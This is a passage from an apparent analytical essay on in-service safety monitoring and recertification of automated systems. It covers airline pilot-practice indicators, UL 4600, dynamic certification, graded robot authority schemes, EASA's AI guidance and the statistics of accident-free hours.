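The indicator is the share of pilots with recent practice, meaning at least three approaches in the past 90 days flown by hand and without the flight director. In simulator trials with unexpected failures, pilots with recent practice recovered 98% of the time and the others 85%. If the share with recent practice is p, the average chance of recovery is 0.98p + 0.85(1 − p). This equals 95% when p is about 77%, so the threshold for p is 77%. A warning when p falls to 85% gives the airline time to react.

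| Pilots with recent practice | Average chance of recovery | One accident per | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.7% | 3.0 million hours | None |
| 80% | 95.4% | 2.2 million hours | The airline explains the fall and schedules practice |
| 70% | 94.1% | 1.7 million hours | Narrower use, and a new set of trials |
| 50% | 91.5% | 1.2 million hours | Pilots without recent practice stop flying until they have a simulator session |

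Narrower use could mean requiring every crew to include a pilot with recent practice, who takes the controls if the autopilot disconnects. If 70% of pilots were in practice and crews were paired at random, only 9% of crews would lack one, so the airline would need to change few rosters. If the practised pilot always took over in time, the accident rate would drop to one in 5 million hours.

In the last row, the response is to suspend the out-of-practice pilots, because suspending the autopilot would make them fly by hand all day, at least until they regained the skill. Returning control to a person is a poor response to a breach when the person has drifted, although many schemes for autonomous machines treat it as the safe one.

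The airline could calculate the share every month from flight recordings. Accidents would reveal a drop much more slowly. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, a drop in the share from 90% to 50% would raise the average accident rate only from one every three years to one every 14 months or so.

The thresholds depend on the two recovery figures, though, and estimating the 85% alone to within three percentage points would take about 540 trials. The figures could drift as new pilots arrived, so the trials would need repeating even if the share stayed the same. An airline could also raise the share by having everyone fly three easy approaches each quarter on clear days. Landman's experiment suggests that such predictable practice would prepare pilots for a surprise less well than varied practice would.

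### Dynamic safety cases

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. Engineers revise an ordinary safety case when somebody decides it needs revising. In the dynamic version, operational data feed into the argument throughout the system's life, and engineers look in advance for the claims most likely to weaken.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how software could do some of this. Some claims would have a monitor that checks an assumption, and others a score for the engineers' confidence. If the assumption failed or the score fell below a set level, such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. It would also record roughly how much work it would take to gather fresh evidence, so that engineers could rerun quick computer checks immediately and save manual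 review for the claims that matter most.

They have built only the part that works before a system enters service, and the in-service monitoring is still a design. The finished part automatically rewrites sections of the argument when the results of a mathematical model change. They demonstrated it on a scenario in which a robot patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down if radiation passes one level and stops if it passes a higher one.

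The automation would be useful, because research shows that people maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent mistakes. A computer can recheck a mathematical property of a robot overnight, but new evidence about pilots' reactions requires testing or observing pilots. Someone would also have to check many claims with a confidence score of 0.95 before that score could be taken to mean that 95% of them are true.

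### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

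A company might claim, for example, that its cars pass within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 100,000 miles. Counting close passes would test that claim directly. Counting complaints about jerky braking would help the company improve its service, but it would test a safety claim only if the safety case included one about braking.

UL 4600 supplies indicators but no recertification, because the company sets the thresholds and crossing one doesn't automatically end any authority's approval. It still goes further than most standards. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023) reviewed road vehicle standards and found only seven with measures for handling changes such as software updates after certification without repeating the whole process. UL 4600 was one of them, with on-road monitoring to verify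 that an update hasn't disrupted the vehicle's intended functions.

The standard covers products that work without human intervention, so there is little reason for it to require measuring the skill of a driver who might take over.

### Approval in stages

Kusnirakova and Buhnova also describe the "dynamic certification" that Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which modelling and testing continue together throughout a system's life. The approval is a list of permitted combinations of use and context. A delivery drone might be approved to carry parcels over an industrial estate by day but not over a school.

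The permitted list changes through three stages of testing. In the early phase, engineers test models and prototypes under tight control, before design changes become expensive. In the transitional phase, they put the system into real or realistic settings under close supervision and deliberately look for situations it can't handle. In the confirmatory phase, the system operates within its permitted list while the developers and the authority watch for failures and for behavior that differs from what users expect. Evidence from any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

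The worked example is a simple simulated grid in which a drone lands on the spot whenever it loses its radio link, possibly on top of a ground robot. Data on how often the link fails would update the model, which would show where the drone could safely fly. This approach suits new systems better than old ones, because a new system can be approved for a few uses at first and more later, while an airliner with 20 years of unrestricted service would lose permissions it already has.

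### Narrowing a machine's authority

The most detailed recent scheme comes from Wybe Labs, a robotics company that has an interest in it because it relies on the company's own benchmarks. In the first version, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that a robot earn permission for one task at one site. The robot starts under supervision and gains "earned" status if it meets set limits. If it later stops meeting them, its permission is suspended and it automatically drops one level of autonomy.

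For a moderately autonomous robot in an institution such as a hospital, their suggested limits include 400 supervised hours and no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in total. A robot whose true intervention rate was twice the limit would still pass this test about 41% of the time. They acknowledge that the figures are proposals without empirical validation.

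The sequel, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, deals with what happens after approval. The approval defines a baseline region, which is the range of states the tests covered. If S(t) is the system's measured state at time t and B is the region, the drift is the shortest distance between them:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero inside the region. If it grows beyond an agreed margin, the system loses some of its authority and must be re-evaluated. Continued deterioration leads to suspension, and the certifier revokes the permission if only retraining or new hardware would fix the problem. The system's authority shrinks automatically, but a human must decide whether to expand it, because good measurements may only mean that the work has become easier.

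In practice nobody can measure Δ as one number, so the system's operator would have to use several partial measurements, and Eide and Holt give no validated thresholds for them. If the worst reading ever recorded set the limit, one faulty sensor could permanently reduce a robot's authority, so they quarantine a bad reading until a second reading or an investigation confirms it. They also separate withdrawing permission from stopping, because a robot that is lifting a patient into a wheelchair should finish the movement before it hands over or shuts down.

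Their discussion of the operating environment is the most useful part for frozen systems. They argue that if the machine hasn't changed but conditions have moved away from those of the original tests, the baseline is no longer a valid comparison. The remedy is to recertify the system under the new conditions or redefine where it may operate.

### What has anyone tested?

The limit on engine shutdowns for long-range twin-engine airliners comes close to condition-based approval, as does the Washington commission's use of overrun counts to hold back automatic trains on further lines. Both schemes count events that happen often enough to be informative. Another element is approving changes in advance. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device that contains AI, it can also approve a plan for future software changes, and updates within the plan then need no new application.

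The newer proposals have much less behind them.

| Proposal | What a breach does | How far it has got | What it measures about operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Puts a safety claim in doubt | Published standard, without approval powers | Little, since the product works without human intervention |
| Hawkins and Ryan Conmy | Requires a rebuttal, limits on use or grounding | Worked example on paper | Nothing directly, though one monitor uses their incident reports |
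| Abeywickrama and colleagues | Reopens a claim | Design stage built, monitoring not built | Nothing |
| Dynamic certification | Changes the list of permitted uses | Simple simulated example | Whether the system does what users expect |
| Eide and Holt | Narrows, suspends or revokes authority | No tests on real or simulated data | Nothing after a one-time qualification |

### EASA's framework for AI

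EASA is developing AI rules that would require monitoring in service. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it for three months of consultation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is due to connect those specifications to the existing aviation rules.

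The specifications would not allow a certified system to learn while in service, so it would not change between updates. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that developers would train models offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. Companies would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that an authority could inspect.

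EASA gives more detail in a concept paper, which is guidance and not law. In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA asks applicants to decide which data to record in service, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that their design assumptions still hold. This is close to the five steps above. The wording doesn't seem to limit "design assumptions" to the machine, so an applicant could presumably include an assumption about how quickly pilots respond.

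EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to "advanced automation", where the person in charge may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

The risk of de-skilling, where using the system erodes people's skills, appears in a different part of the framework. EASA slides from November 2025, published by ICAO, list it in an "ethics-based assessment" with subjects such as privacy, bias and attachment to the machine. Under Issue 02, the applicant assesses whether users are likely to lose skills, then analyses what training they need and provides it. The slides also mention continuous assessment of the ethics-based aspects, which could include reassessing de-skilling after approval.

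This objective requires more than most approval rules do, and it applies to the company that designs the system, which can still change it. But the objective has no indicator or threshold. An applicant could reasonably conclude that a yearly refresher was enough, and nobody would have to measure whether users kept their skills. Moving de-skilling into the continuous safety assessment would subject it to the same targets and thresholds as the machine's performance.

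According to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*, aviation professionals gave eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and some worried about de-skilling.

### How much do accident-free hours prove?

Monitoring only the accident record, without the indicators, takes far too long when accidents are rare. If accidents happen at a constant rate μ per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−μn), which falls to 5% when μn is about 3. So after n hours without an accident, the authority can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

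To support a claim of one accident in 10 million hours, a fleet needs to fly 30 million hours without an accident. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take ten years to do this. If one accident happened in that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours. The same fleet would need a thousand years to demonstrate that it meets the FAA's limit for a single catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion hours.

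Drift makes the calculation worse because old hours may not reflect how pilots fly now. Ten clean years show that the average rate was low, but the pilots of the first five years may have been in much better practice than those of the last five. An authority that wanted evidence about the past year alone would have 3 million hours, enough to show only that the rate was below one per million hours. If the software were updated monthly, each version would collect only 250,000 hours, enough to show that the rate was below about one per 83,000 hours.

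Wybe Labs' limits have this problem too. Even if a robot completed all 400 supervised hours without any intervention, that would only show that its intervention rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit.

Evidence from service can still add to what an authority knows from tests and analysis. It is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at proving that it is safe. Two crashes within five months, for example, were enough for regulators to ground the 737 MAX.

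### Proxies and false alarms

Most schemes therefore rely on proxies, which are more frequent events whose rate is supposed to track the accident rate. Actual handovers to the operator are a natural choice, but they are still rare. At one disconnection per 100,000 hours, the fleet of a thousand airliners would have only about 30 a year. Showing that crews recover at least 95% of the time would take about 60 handovers without a failure, or two years of data. Even crews that recovered 97% of the time would have only a 16% chance of 60 successes in a row.

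Simulator results, near misses and hand-flown approaches are more plentiful than accidents, but they are only indirect evidence of the accident risk that the authority cares about. Somebody has to show that each measure predicts accidents, and keep checking in case pilots learn to avoid whatever is counted.

More indicators also mean more false alarms. Suppose a company checks 20 safety-case indicators every month, and each has a 1% chance per check of crossing its threshold by luck. The company would get two or three false alarms a year, and an authority with 50 such approvals would have about 120 a year to investigate. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

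Eide and Holt propose matching the response to the reliability of the trigger. A doubtful signal leads to closer monitoring or more supervision, and only a confirmed or severe one leads to suspension. This seems right, and the invented example with pilots works the same way. The question of who investigates remains open.

### Who holds the data, and who would report a breach?

The manufacturer writes the safety case for an airliner, but the airline employs the pilots and holds much of the data about how they fly. The authority issues the approval but doesn't routinely have the detailed analysis or the flight recordings. Continuous or condition-based recertification would require someone to move data between the three.

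The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants them to share in any commercial benefit from their data. It told Halldale that companies should use the data only with pilots' collective consent and never to punish them. An airline could report an indicator such as the share of pilots with recent practice without naming anyone, and so without breaking that principle. This would be harder for an airline with only a dozen pilots, because colleagues could probably guess who had lowered the figure.

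Authorities also need people who can judge the data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking what expertise, documents and audit access an authority needs, and which evidence it should send to an independent assessor. It recommends that each authority set up a group of safety, data and human factors specialists. Small authorities may struggle to staff one and might do better to share assessments with others.

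Even a capable authority depends on companies that would lose money by reporting a breach. A company may choose a lenient threshold, classify an event as something else or decide that a fault didn't need reporting, as the airline that repaired cracked DC-10 pylons did. It could also encourage operators to handle problems quietly, and the fall in reports would then look like an improvement. Eide and Holt point out that if a suspension is effectively permanent, companies have a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. They propose a defined process for lifting a suspension, which includes a period when a person confirms the robot's actions, a supervised trial and an audit.

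Automatic recording would remove some of the temptation to underreport, because the aircraft would log each approach whether or not anyone reported it. An authority could also treat missing data as a breach, so a company would gain nothing by leaving a recorder broken. Eide and Holt want safeguards for the monitoring equipment, since a false signal could hide drift or force a needless stop. A company could still choose indicators that it expected to pass, so the authority would have to approve the indicators along with the machine.

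### Do any of the proposals monitor operators?

Hardly any proposals for continuous certification monitor the operators' skill. In their example of a self-driving car, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy monitor the camera's calibration but not the skill of anyone who might have to take over. Eide and Holt require the approval to specify the qualifications of the person who receives control and how quickly that person must respond. But their continuous measurements cover the robot and its surroundings, so they would not show that a supervisor qualified five years ago and has rarely intervened since.

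Projects on human factors consider people more closely, but mostly before approval. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *HUCAN*, a European project on air traffic automation, that certification must become a continuous process. Under their method, designers allow for typical reaction times and differences in how people interpret information, but the method doesn't specify how to detect whether controllers' reactions have slowed ten years later. EASA's questions for regulators cover whether the expected human role is realistic and, separately, how companies will detect problems after deployment. The listed problems include data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour, but not operators' loss of skill.

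These methods could also cover operators. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, for example, could be applied to the assumption behind the 737 MAX's "major" rating, that crews would immediately counter an unwanted stabiliser movement. The challenge to that assumption would be that crews in service take longer, and the evidence would come from flight recordings and unannounced simulator sessions with all the alerts active. The Lion Air flight before the first crash would have been evidence of this kind, because the crew countered several nose-down movements before they realised what was happening.

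After the crash, the FAA did reassess the risk. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate, which US House investigators later published, assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the failure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.
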